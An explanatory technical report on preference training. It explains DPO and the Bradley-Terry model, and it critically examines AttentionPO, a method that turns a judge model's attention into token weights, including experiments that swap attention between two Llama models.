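# Using one model's internal signals to guide another model's preference training, and how this differs from weak-to-strong generalisation

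## What are preference training, token weights and internal signals?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then adjust it to give answers people want. One way to do this is preference training. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled, and change the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable relative to the worse ones.

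A second model can supply the labels for preference training. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation studies what happens when the labelling model is weaker than the one trained on its labels. A second model can also leave the labels unchanged and supply weights that set how much each token of an answer counts in training. These weights may come from the model's internal computation rather than from text it writes. In this report, the supervising model is the one whose labels, probabilities or internal signals shape the training, and the trained model is the one whose parameters change.

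### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ ($w$ for "win", $l$ for "loss"). A person or a model can choose which answer is preferred. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of UltraFeedback, a common dataset in this research. In the first, several models write four answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 grades them for instruction-following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest grade becomes $y_w$, and one of the other three, chosen at random, becomes $y_l$. In the second, a scoring model called PairRM ranks five answers, and the top and bottom answers become $y_w$ and $y_l$.

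To learn from such pairs one needs a formula that connects the quality of two answers to the chance that a labeller prefers the first. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one gives about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

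### Direct preference optimisation

The older procedure trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps, and their method, DPO, is the basis of most of what follows. They kept the older goal, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. That goal has an exact mathematical solution. Solving it backwards for the reward gives

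$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the whole answer under the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the goal penalises straying. $Z(x)$ is practically impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same constant for both answers, and it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Write $\ell(y)$ for the first logarithm in the equation above, the one that compares the two models on the answer $y$. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

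$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\,]\big).$$

At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the logarithm is +4 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one, with $\beta=0.1$. The difference of 10, multiplied by $\beta$, is 1, which gives a predicted preference of 73% and a loss of 0.31. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, with a stronger push on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

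### The same loss, token by token

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum. Write $\ell^t$ for the log-probability ratio of token $t$, that is, the log of how much more likely the trained model makes that token than the reference model does, given everything before it. The DPO loss then becomes

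$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{t} 1\cdot \ell_w^{\,t} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} 1\cdot \ell_l^{\,t}\right).$$

The 1s are redundant, but they show that every token has a weight of exactly 1. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) call this "uniform summation" in *Se-DPO*. A token-weighted method replaces the 1s with other numbers. Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both scale their weights to average 1 within each answer, so that the weights shift emphasis between tokens without adding to the total.

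Why bother? One wrong date can make a 200-word answer the worse of two, yet DPO pushes down all 200 words, with the same coefficient on the date as on every "the". Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, had GPT-4 assign a reward to each token in 1,000 samples from two datasets. In the preferred answers of the instruction-following set, the top 35.6% of tokens held 80% of the total reward. (That is GPT-4's opinion of which tokens matter, not a measurement of what swayed the labellers.)

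Even with equal weights, tokens can contribute unequally. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed in *From r to Q* that $\beta\ell^t$ can serve as the implicit reward a DPO model gives token $t$. These rewards differ from token to token, so ordinary DPO already partly distinguishes important tokens from unimportant ones. However, their mathematics also shows that one can move reward between tokens in an answer without changing the answer's total, and the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on totals. The labels therefore do not determine which tokens deserve credit, so a weighting scheme has to rely on an assumption or an additional source of information.

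### Attention weights, layers and heads

One candidate source is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this network design, which today's language models build on. A transformer holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token of the text, and updates these lists in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, attention lets the hidden state of one token draw on those of other tokens. According to *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026), information passes between positions only through attention.

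It works by comparison. From each token's hidden state the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each of them a short list of numbers. When it updates token $t$, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including $t$, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

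where $d$ is the length of the lists. The share $a_{t,i}$ is the attention weight of token $i$ for token $t$. The network adds up the values in these proportions and feeds the result into the new hidden state. Tokens after $t$ get no share, because a model that writes from left to right must not look ahead.

Each layer runs several such comparisons side by side, called heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer and 6 layers in the part that writes the output. LLaMA-3-8B, which is often used in this research, has 32 layers. A word therefore has no single attention weight until someone picks a layer and decides how to combine its heads. Researchers also haven't settled what a large attention weight means. Some have changed a model's attention weights without changing its predictions, and Huang and colleagues, who build a training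 method on attention, say they do not assume it is interpretable.

### Language models as judges

Researchers also use language models to compare answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave this practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge. The judge model is given a question and told either to pick the better of two answers or to score a single answer. GPT-4's judgements matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

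The judges also had systematic faults. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 about 90% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. These are 2023 models and the exact rates are out of date, but the standard remedy for the order effect, running every comparison in both orders, is still in use.

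*FairJudge* (2026) notes that judge models are now used in training as well as evaluation. When a judge compares two answers, it computes attention weights over every token of both before producing a verdict. Training usually uses only the verdict, but Huang and colleagues' AttentionPO turns the attention weights into token weights for DPO.

### Labels and token weights are separate jobs

A supervising model can therefore decide which answer in a pair is better, or decide how much weight each token gets. A wrong label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, so training pushes up the answer it should have pushed down. Changing the token weights cannot cause this reversal as long as no weight is negative. Training still pushes the preferred answer's tokens up and the rejected answer's tokens down, and only the size of each push changes. Badly chosen weights can still do harm, for example if most of the weight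 lands on punctuation.

Yang and colleagues rely on this separation when they use a small model to help train a much larger one. The small model leaves the dataset's labels unchanged and only picks the tokens worth training on, in effect giving the others a weight of 0. They reason that a weak model may be able to do this even when it can't be trusted to supply the answers.

The preference labels and the token weights can come from the same model or from different ones. If GPT-4 chose the labels and a Llama model supplied the weights, a good result might come entirely from GPT-4's labels. Comparing the result with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, which weights all tokens equally, isolates the effect of the weights.

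### Which signals are internal?

An internal signal is a quantity researchers read from a model's computation rather than from the text it generates. Attention weights and hidden states are clear examples. Token probabilities are harder to classify, and the disagreement about them comes mostly from work on knowledge distillation.

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce what another model, the teacher, computes. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) established the standard form, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs. Later versions also match hidden states or attention. Token weighting differs because its loss does not require the trained model's attention to resemble the supervising model's.

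Distillation researchers call a method "white-box" if it needs access to the teacher's computation and "black-box" if it needs only the teacher's text. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) includes both token probabilities and hidden representations in the teacher's "internal states". *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) also classes methods that use token probabilities as white-box, but lists these probabilities separately from internal representations. *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) distinguishes more sharply between matching intermediate hidden states and matching the final output distribution. Zhao and colleagues call log-probability ratios "internal signals".

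Both usages are defensible. The probabilities are the last thing a transformer computes, and the text is a series of choices made from them, so they contain far more information than the text does. But they are also the model's literal output, and they are what its training adjusts. They are also easier to transfer between models than hidden states or attention. Matching hidden states often means deciding which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of the other, and Swift and Psounis point out that matching attention head by head works only if both models have the same number of heads. The safest usage reserves "internal signal" for attention and hidden states and treats token probabilities as a borderline case.

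### How researchers score the results

Most of the experiments in this area report three benchmarks, and in all three a language model does the scoring.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. The model under test answers each one, and the judge compares its answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model, so 50% means parity with the baseline. Long answers inflate it. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and then to be detailed, and its raw win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then recompute the win rate with the length difference set to zero. Between the same two prompts,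 this length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline.

Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected them from 200,000 user prompts in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale and in both orders. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the 1,000 judgments into a win rate. Li and colleagues also found that, among 20 leading models of the time, Arena-Hard could tell 87.4% of pairs apart with confidence, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, so a difference of a tenth of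 a point on MT-Bench is weak evidence that one model is better.

Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for all three benchmarks, so their scores can be compared with one another, but not directly with published results that used a different judge. The 80% agreement with people that Zheng and colleagues measured was for GPT-4, not GPT-4o-mini.

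## How does a model's attention become token weights for preference training?

Huang and colleagues' method, AttentionPO, derives token weights from a model's attention while that model judges the two answers in a preference pair. The judging model is normally the reference model, though one side experiment used a different model's attention. Huang and colleagues hypothesise that the tokens a judge attends to matter most for the quality of an answer.

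### Attention Based Credit, the forerunner

The idea comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older training procedure in which a reward model gives one score to each complete answer. The score doesn't show which of the answer's several hundred tokens contributed to it. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the tokens using attention that the reward model has already computed. Its method, Attention Based Credit, takes the last layer's attention at the point where the reward model produces its score, averages it over the heads, and rescales it so that the shares of the answer's tokens add up to 1. Each token then receives its share of the score. If an answer scores 5 and one token has 20% of the attention, that token gets a reward of 1.

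In Chan and colleagues' experiments, one model's attention guided another model's training. In the largest test, a reward model with 3 billion parameters supervised a language model with 7 billion. The average reward during training was 5.78 with the ordinary method and 6.55 with Attention Based Credit. A control that divided the score equally among the tokens reached 6.44, so about 86% of the gain came from spreading the reward across tokens, and the rest came from weighting it by attention. On summarisation, the three methods hardly differed. Attention Based Credit did best in the smallest task, writing positive film reviews with GPT-2, where it reached 8.32, compared with 7.21 for the ordinary method and 6.60 for equal shares. In that task, Chan and colleagues also tried using the attention of the model writing the reviews instead of the reward model's, and the results were about as good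 as with ordinary training.

Attention Based Credit did poorly in a later test. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, trained Llama-3-8B to answer questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its average reward from 2.51 to 3.97, while Attention Based Credit left it at 2.48. They say this is because attention does not capture which tokens the reward model's score depends on. Their results call for some caution because they were promoting a rival method, which credits each token with the change in the predicted score when that token is added. Still, Attention Based Credit also earned less reward than ordinary training in their three other direct comparisons using the same algorithm.

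Attention also doesn't show whether a token is good or bad. A reward model may attend to a token for either reason, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that every token in an answer gets a reward of the same sign. AttentionPO has the same problem. If the better of two answers contains a factual error and the judge attends to it, training will reinforce the error more strongly than the rest of the answer.

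### From a verdict to token weights

AttentionPO derives token weights from the reference model's attention, without a reward model. The reference model receives the question and both answers, but not the preference label, and is instructed to reply with "A" or "B" for the better answer. Because this verdict is a single token, one pass through the network is enough. Huang and colleagues take the last layer's attention from the verdict to every token of both answers and average it over the heads. They then swap the two answers, run the prompt again and average each token's two values, because judge models tend to favour one position. The procedure adds two passes per preference pair, whereas some methods that compute weights from token probabilities have to train an additional model first.

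The method then discards the verdict. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the original label stands, and the judge's attention while making that choice still sets the token weights.

Some of the attention goes to the question and the instructions, so the raw attention values for an answer's tokens add up to less than 1. Huang and colleagues divide each value by the answer's total, which gives every token $t$ a share $a^t$ of its answer's attention. They do this separately for each answer, so the shares don't reflect whether one answer drew more attention overall than the other.

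The first and last few tokens of an answer can differ between the judging prompt and the training text, because how a tokeniser splits text depends partly on the neighbouring characters. Huang and colleagues align the two token sequences using edit distance, a standard method for sequences that differ slightly, and give any token without a match a weight of 0. In most cases, more than 95% of the tokens match.

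### The attention sink

The first token of an answer needs special treatment because it receives a disproportionate share of the attention. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models Huang and colleagues tested, the first token received 8.25% of an answer's attention on average, and the second received 2.11%. If attention were spread equally across an answer of 357 tokens, the average length of the preferred answers in that dataset, each token would receive 0.28%.

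Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this pattern in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. Attention shares have to add up to 1, so a token must attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. The first tokens of a text are convenient targets because they are visible to all later ones. In one of their experiments, the content of these first tokens mattered little. They limited Llama-2-13B to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when they kept the book's first four tokens in place of four recent ones, and 5.60 when they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks.

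That explains the first token of a text, but the answers in a judging prompt start partway through. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks that form on other tokens, mostly in the middle layers, and last for a varying number of layers. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list strong delimiters and words with little meaning among the usual sinks. The opening token of an answer may well behave like one of these, though neither paper covers judging prompts specifically.

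Huang and colleagues found that the opening tokens in their data were mostly stock phrases. For answers of at least five tokens, they therefore reset the first token's share to $1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and rescaled the other shares to fill the remainder. This does not correct attention sinks later in the answer, such as those on punctuation.

### The weighted loss

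The last step is to multiply each share by the length of the answer. This gives the token weight $\omega^t = |y|\,a^t$, which averages 1 within every answer. The loss is the token-by-token DPO loss with these weights in place of the 1s:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \sum_{t} \omega_w^{\,t}\, \ell_w^{\,t} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} \omega_l^{\,t}\, \ell_l^{\,t}.$$

As before, $\ell^t$ is the log-probability ratio of token $t$ between the trained model and the reference model.

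Take a preferred answer of four tokens with log-probability ratios of 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0. With uniform weighting they add up to 0.6. Now suppose the judge's attention falls mainly on the third token, with shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. Multiplying by four gives token weights of 0.4, 0.4, 2.8 and 0.4, and the weighted sum is

$$0.4(0.2) + 0.4(-0.1) + 2.8(0.5) + 0.4(0) = 1.44.$$

If the attention falls mostly on the first two tokens instead, with shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.36. The answer, the label and the trained model are the same in all three cases. However, the answer's implicit reward (this sum times $\beta$) is 2.4 times as large in the second case as in the first, and 40% smaller in the third.

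What the model learns from the pair depends on the gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t \omega_w^{\,t}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_w^{\,t}) - \sum_t \omega_l^{\,t}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_l^{\,t})\right].$$

Here $\pi(y^t)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to token $t$ after everything before it. Each token's push is proportional to its weight, so with the shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the coefficient on the third token's push is seven times as large as on any other token's. The weights also affect the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which sets the overall strength of the push for the pair. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005, so this effect is tiny in a short answer.

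### The derivation and its error bound

Huang and colleagues derive this loss the way Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. They start from the same objective but multiply the penalty for diverging from the reference model by the token weights, so the penalty is larger on important tokens. They argue that these tokens need a tighter limit, even though they are the ones one most wants to change, because they also account for most of the reward and the model therefore has the most to gain from over-optimising them.

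The derivation is only approximate. Rafailov and colleagues could solve their version exactly because it reduces to a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is smallest when they are identical. This works only if the answers are sampled from the same distribution that appears inside the logarithm. With token weights, the model samples answers from its ordinary probabilities, but the logarithm contains weighted ones. Huang and colleagues therefore call their solution "near-optimal" and prove a bound on the error.

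AttentionPO also departs from the theory because its judge processes both answers together. An answer's token weights, and hence its implicit reward, can therefore change when it is paired with a different answer, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single reward regardless of the alternative.

The error bound concerns the total variation distance between the true optimum and the approximate one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so it can never exceed 1. If the average answer length $L$ is about the same for all the models involved, the bound simplifies to

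$$\text{distance} \le 2\sqrt{\delta\, C\, L},$$

where $\delta$ is the furthest that any token weight lies from 1, and $C$ is the largest log-probability ratio of any token, ignoring its sign.

The paper's own statistics are enough to test the bound. On the Instruct data, the largest share in a preferred answer averages 0.0915, and the average length is 357 tokens. That makes the largest token weight about 33 and $\delta$ about 32. This is a rough figure and probably too low, since $\delta$ has to cover every answer and not just a typical one. For the bound to fall below 1, $C$ must be less than $1/(4 \times 32 \times 357)$, or about 0.00002, which means training could not change the probability of any token by more than about 0.002%. If a single token's probability changes by 10%, the bound is already about 68, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1.

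The proof shows that the true optimum and the approximate one both lie close to the solution of ordinary DPO. Even a tight bound would therefore be no argument for the method, because the guarantee is strong only where token weighting makes almost no difference.

### Two Llama models and their data

The case for AttentionPO therefore depends on experiments. Huang and colleagues took their two main models and a dataset for each from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). Both models have 8 billion parameters.

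Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT (the SFT model) is the weaker of the two. Meng and colleagues made it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. They started with the raw Llama-3-8B and trained it on UltraChat-200k, an open collection of dialogues. The SFT model's preference data are the 61,135 training pairs in the version of UltraFeedback that GPT-4 graded.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is Meta's own release, which Meta tuned far more extensively by a procedure it has not fully disclosed. For this model, Meng and colleagues built the other version of UltraFeedback, which has 59,876 training pairs. The Instruct model wrote all the answers, and the reward model PairRM ranked them.

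In both datasets, then, the labels come from outside the two Llama models. Training made a single pass through the data, about 2,000 steps.

### AttentionPO against DPO and SimPO

SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, is the strongest competing method in most of the comparisons. It uses no reference model. Its reward is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, and training aims to make the preferred answer's reward exceed the rejected answer's by a set margin. Like DPO, it weights all tokens within an answer equally. The scores below are from Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

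| Trained model | Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 9.20 | 4.63 | 5.47 | 9.92 |
| SFT | DPO | 22.88 | 17.70 | 6.54 | 38.54 |
| SFT | SimPO | 32.26 | 29.11 | 6.13 | 47.01 |
| SFT | AttentionPO | 21.55 | 20.23 | 6.52 | 49.72 |
| Instruct | none | 33.60 | 32.60 | 6.78 | 37.57 |
| Instruct | DPO | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
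| Instruct | SimPO | 56.79 | 47.73 | 6.51 | 54.94 |
| Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |

On the Instruct model, AttentionPO's length-controlled win rate was almost 12 points higher than DPO's and 4 points higher than SimPO's. Its MT-Bench score was 0.41 higher than the starting model's. The paper's introduction gives this gain as 1.41, which is an error. On Arena-Hard, AttentionPO scored lower than both DPO and SimPO.

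The results for the SFT model are much weaker. AttentionPO was slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and almost 11 points worse than SimPO. Its one clear win was on Arena-Hard, and length may be part of the reason, since its answers there averaged 1,157 tokens, against 921 for DPO and 796 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues had warned that Arena-Hard might favour long answers because it has no length penalty. Huang and colleagues conclude that verbosity does not explain their gains, since AttentionPO's answers are no longer than those of the starting model or the other methods. That is true of the starting model, which averaged 1,254 tokens, but not of DPO or SimPO. The AlpacaEval scores are also consistent with a length effect, since AttentionPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO but a slightly lower length-controlled one. On the Instruct model, the three methods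 produced answers of similar length, so length is a much weaker explanation there.

Huang and colleagues ran the evaluations three times. On the Instruct model, the length-controlled averages were 60.2% for AttentionPO, 57.0% for SimPO and 49.0% for DPO, with margins of error of about half a point. These gaps are too large to be noise in the sampling or the judging. But all three rounds scored the same trained models, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the models were trained again.

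Another weakness is that Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for AttentionPO themselves but downloaded the DPO models from Meng and colleagues, who had chosen the settings for those models. The comparison may therefore reflect differences other than the token weights. Training DPO in the same code with the same settings would have been a cleaner test.

The released models' scores depend heavily on the evaluation. Meng and colleagues, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, scored their DPO-trained Instruct model at 32.6% on Arena-Hard, while Huang and colleagues scored the same model at 54.0%.

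The paper also tests a third model, Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on the same dialogues as the SFT model. AttentionPO beat DPO on length-controlled win rate (22.4% to 18.6%) and narrowly on Arena-Hard, but scored lower on MT-Bench (5.36 to 5.85).

### Which parts of the method matter?

Huang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, always on the Instruct model. Leaving the attention sink in place made little difference except on MT-Bench, where the score fell from 7.19 to 6.93. They write that leaving it in was worse on every benchmark, but in their results the length-controlled win rate is slightly higher with the sink (61.1%) than without it (60.8%). Dropping the multiplication by answer length did more damage, at least on Arena-Hard, where the score fell from 52.1% to 44.6%.

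Huang and colleagues compared attention from layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32. The last layer did best, which fits their hypothesis, but the first layer also did better than the middle ones. In the first layer, no information has yet passed between positions, so the attention from the verdict can depend on little more than which token it falls on and how far away that token is. It can't reflect what the answer means or how it compares with the other one. If attention is useful because the model is judging the answers, the first layer should do worst. Huang and colleagues don't explain why it did better than the middle layers.

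They also tried attention rollout, which combines attention from all the layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to the final output. It did worse than the last layer alone on all four scores, with a length-controlled win rate of 54.8%, possibly because it includes the middle layers, which had done badly on their own.

Another variant took the weights from ratings the model wrote instead of from its attention. The model had to split each answer into short parts and rate the importance of each part from 1 to 5. It often failed to reproduce the answer accurately, so Huang and colleagues kept only the pairs in which at least 90% of the tokens in both answers matched the originals. That left 10,111 training pairs, about a sixth of the data, and they trained on these up to five times instead of once. The resulting model scored 61.4% on Arena-Hard, more than 9 points above AttentionPO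 and above every other method they tested on the Instruct model. It scored about 3 points below AttentionPO on the length-controlled win rate and was also lower on MT-Bench. The filtering and extra passes make the comparison uneven, but the result is evidence that useful token weights need not come from an internal signal.

Huang and colleagues left out an obvious control, which was to shuffle each answer's weights among its tokens and train on the result. If the shuffled weights had worked as well, the gain could not have come from attention picking out the right tokens. This check is worth running because the equal-shares control in Attention Based Credit captured most of the gain in the dialogue task.

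### Which tokens get the most weight?

Huang and colleagues also list the tokens with the largest average shares. For the SFT model, most are words of judgement such as "True", "False", "Yes", "No", "Positive" and "Negative". For the Instruct model, the list also includes the stems of negations, such as "doesn" and "wouldn" (the tokeniser splits off the "'t").

This ranking is only weak evidence that a judge's attention finds the words that decide whether an answer is right, because the shares within an answer add up to 1 and tokens in short answers therefore have larger shares on average. "True" has an average share of 0.124 in the preferred answers for the SFT model, about what each token in an eight-token answer would get if all counted equally. Words like "True" and "Negative" are often the whole answer to a classification question. The top entry among the rejected answers is the fragment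 "Ye", with an average share of 0.82, which is hard to reach except in an answer of one or two tokens. Multiplying each share by the length of its answer would remove this distortion, but Huang and colleagues ranked the tokens by share alone.

The negations are better evidence, because they usually occur inside full sentences. In a preferred answer of average length, the 0.064 share of "doesn" would be about 23 times an equal share. However, the token with the largest share on the Instruct model's list is "(Note", which opens an aside. An exclamation mark followed by two line breaks is also in the top ten for rejected answers. Neither token has much to do with whether an answer is correct, and the second looks like the delimiters that Su and colleagues list among the usual attention sinks.

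## What happened when two models were trained on each other's attention?

AttentionPO normally takes its token weights from a copy of the model it is about to train. The loss doesn't require this, because the weights are only numbers attached to tokens, and any model that can process the two answers can supply them. In a short appendix, Huang and colleagues trained the SFT model with weights from the Instruct model's attention, and the Instruct model with weights from the SFT model's attention.

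The paper describes no other change. Each trained model kept its own preference pairs and labels, and the loss still compared it with its own starting copy. The two models share a tokeniser, so a weight computed by one applies to the same token in the other.

### The scores

| Trained model | Token weights | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Arena-Hard (%) |
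|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | untrained | 9.20 | 4.63 | 5.47 | 9.92 |
| SFT | uniform (DPO) | 22.88 | 17.70 | 6.54 | 38.54 |
| SFT | own attention | 21.55 | 20.23 | 6.52 | 49.72 |
| SFT | Instruct's attention | 26.97 | 27.74 | 6.44 | 58.21 |
| Instruct | untrained | 33.60 | 32.60 | 6.78 | 37.57 |
| Instruct | uniform (DPO) | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Instruct | own attention | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
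| Instruct | SFT's attention | 48.54 | 44.67 | 6.99 | 45.71 |

The SFT model did better when trained on the Instruct model's attention than on its own. Its length-controlled win rate was 5 points higher and its Arena-Hard score more than 8 points higher, but its MT-Bench score was slightly lower. The Instruct model did worse on all four scores when trained on the SFT model's attention than on its own, by 12 points on the length-controlled win rate and 6 on Arena-Hard.

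Huang and colleagues conclude that a weaker model's attention still helps, but less than a stronger model's. Their evidence that it helps is that the Instruct model trained this way beat the untrained Instruct model on every benchmark.

### Did the weaker model's attention help?

The comparison with the untrained model can't settle this, because it combines the effect of the SFT model's token weights with that of the labelled pairs. A comparison with the DPO scores comes closest to isolating the effect of the weights. Those scores are in the same table, but the paper's discussion of the exchange doesn't mention them. Subtracting the DPO scores gives the following.

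| Trained model | Attention from | Length-controlled | Raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | −1.33 | +2.53 | −0.02 | +11.18 |
| SFT | Instruct | +4.09 | +10.04 | −0.10 | +19.67 |
| Instruct | SFT | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.26 | −8.27 |
| Instruct | Instruct | +11.75 | +13.57 | +0.46 | −1.92 |

Training the Instruct model with the SFT model's attention raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 14.9 points. DPO raised it by 15.4, so the labels alone can account for the whole gain. On Arena-Hard, the model gained 8.1 points with the SFT model's attention, about half of the 16.4 it gained with DPO. On MT-Bench, it scored a quarter of a point higher with the SFT model's attention than with DPO.

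Labels can easily produce gains of this size without token weights. In Meng and colleagues' own evaluation, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, ordinary DPO raised the Instruct model's length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 40.3%. When they later ranked the model's answers with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, instead of PairRM, DPO reached 48.2%.

The small differences on AlpacaEval are well within the noise. Meng and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.4 points for the win rates of the two DPO models, so gaps of 0.48 and 0.05 mean nothing. The Arena-Hard loss is harder to dismiss. Their 95% confidence interval for the DPO-trained Instruct model ran from 30.3% to 34.8%, or about 2 points either way, and the loss is roughly four times that. (These margins come from a different judge, so they are only a guide.)

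MT-Bench is therefore the only benchmark on which the weaker model's attention beat uniform weighting. The gain is modest, and DPO was easy to beat because it had left the Instruct model slightly below its score before training. IPO, a variant of DPO that changes the loss but still weights all tokens equally, also scored 6.99 in Huang and colleagues' tests. Meng and colleagues caution that small differences on MT-Bench may be random.

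### Is DPO a fair baseline?

The DPO models, which Meng and colleagues had trained two years earlier, differ from the AttentionPO models in more than their token weights. Meng and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs and made fewer than 500 updates in one pass through the data. Huang and colleagues used batches of 32, so they made about four times as many updates. They also set $\beta$ to 0.005, half the smallest value Meng and colleagues tried for DPO, and picked the best of several checkpoints saved during training.

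The choice of $\beta$ alone can determine whether a DPO model performs well or badly. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B with seven values of $\beta$ and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Ordinary DPO did best with $\beta$ at about 0.02. Below that its scores fell sharply, and at 0.002 it had lost almost all of its performance. Their learning rate was ten times that of Huang and colleagues, so the Llama models' scores may not start to fall at the same value. Still, a DPO model trained with AttentionPO's settings could have scored well above or well below the one in the table.

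The SFT model's attention would have been worse than no weighting if matched DPO had scored higher, and might have helped if matched DPO had scored lower. The finding that this attention "adds nothing" on AlpacaEval is therefore provisional, as is every claim that attention beats uniform weighting, including the paper's main results.

The comparison between the two sources of attention mostly avoids this problem, because Huang and colleagues trained all four attention-weighted models themselves and report one set of hyperparameters for AttentionPO. They tuned $\beta$ using each model's own attention, which if anything favours that attention, but the SFT model still did better with the Instruct model's attention.

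### Whose attention, and whose model?

The four runs form a two-by-two design in which each model's attention supervised both models. This can help show whether the Instruct model's attention is better for any trained model or whether each model does best with its own.

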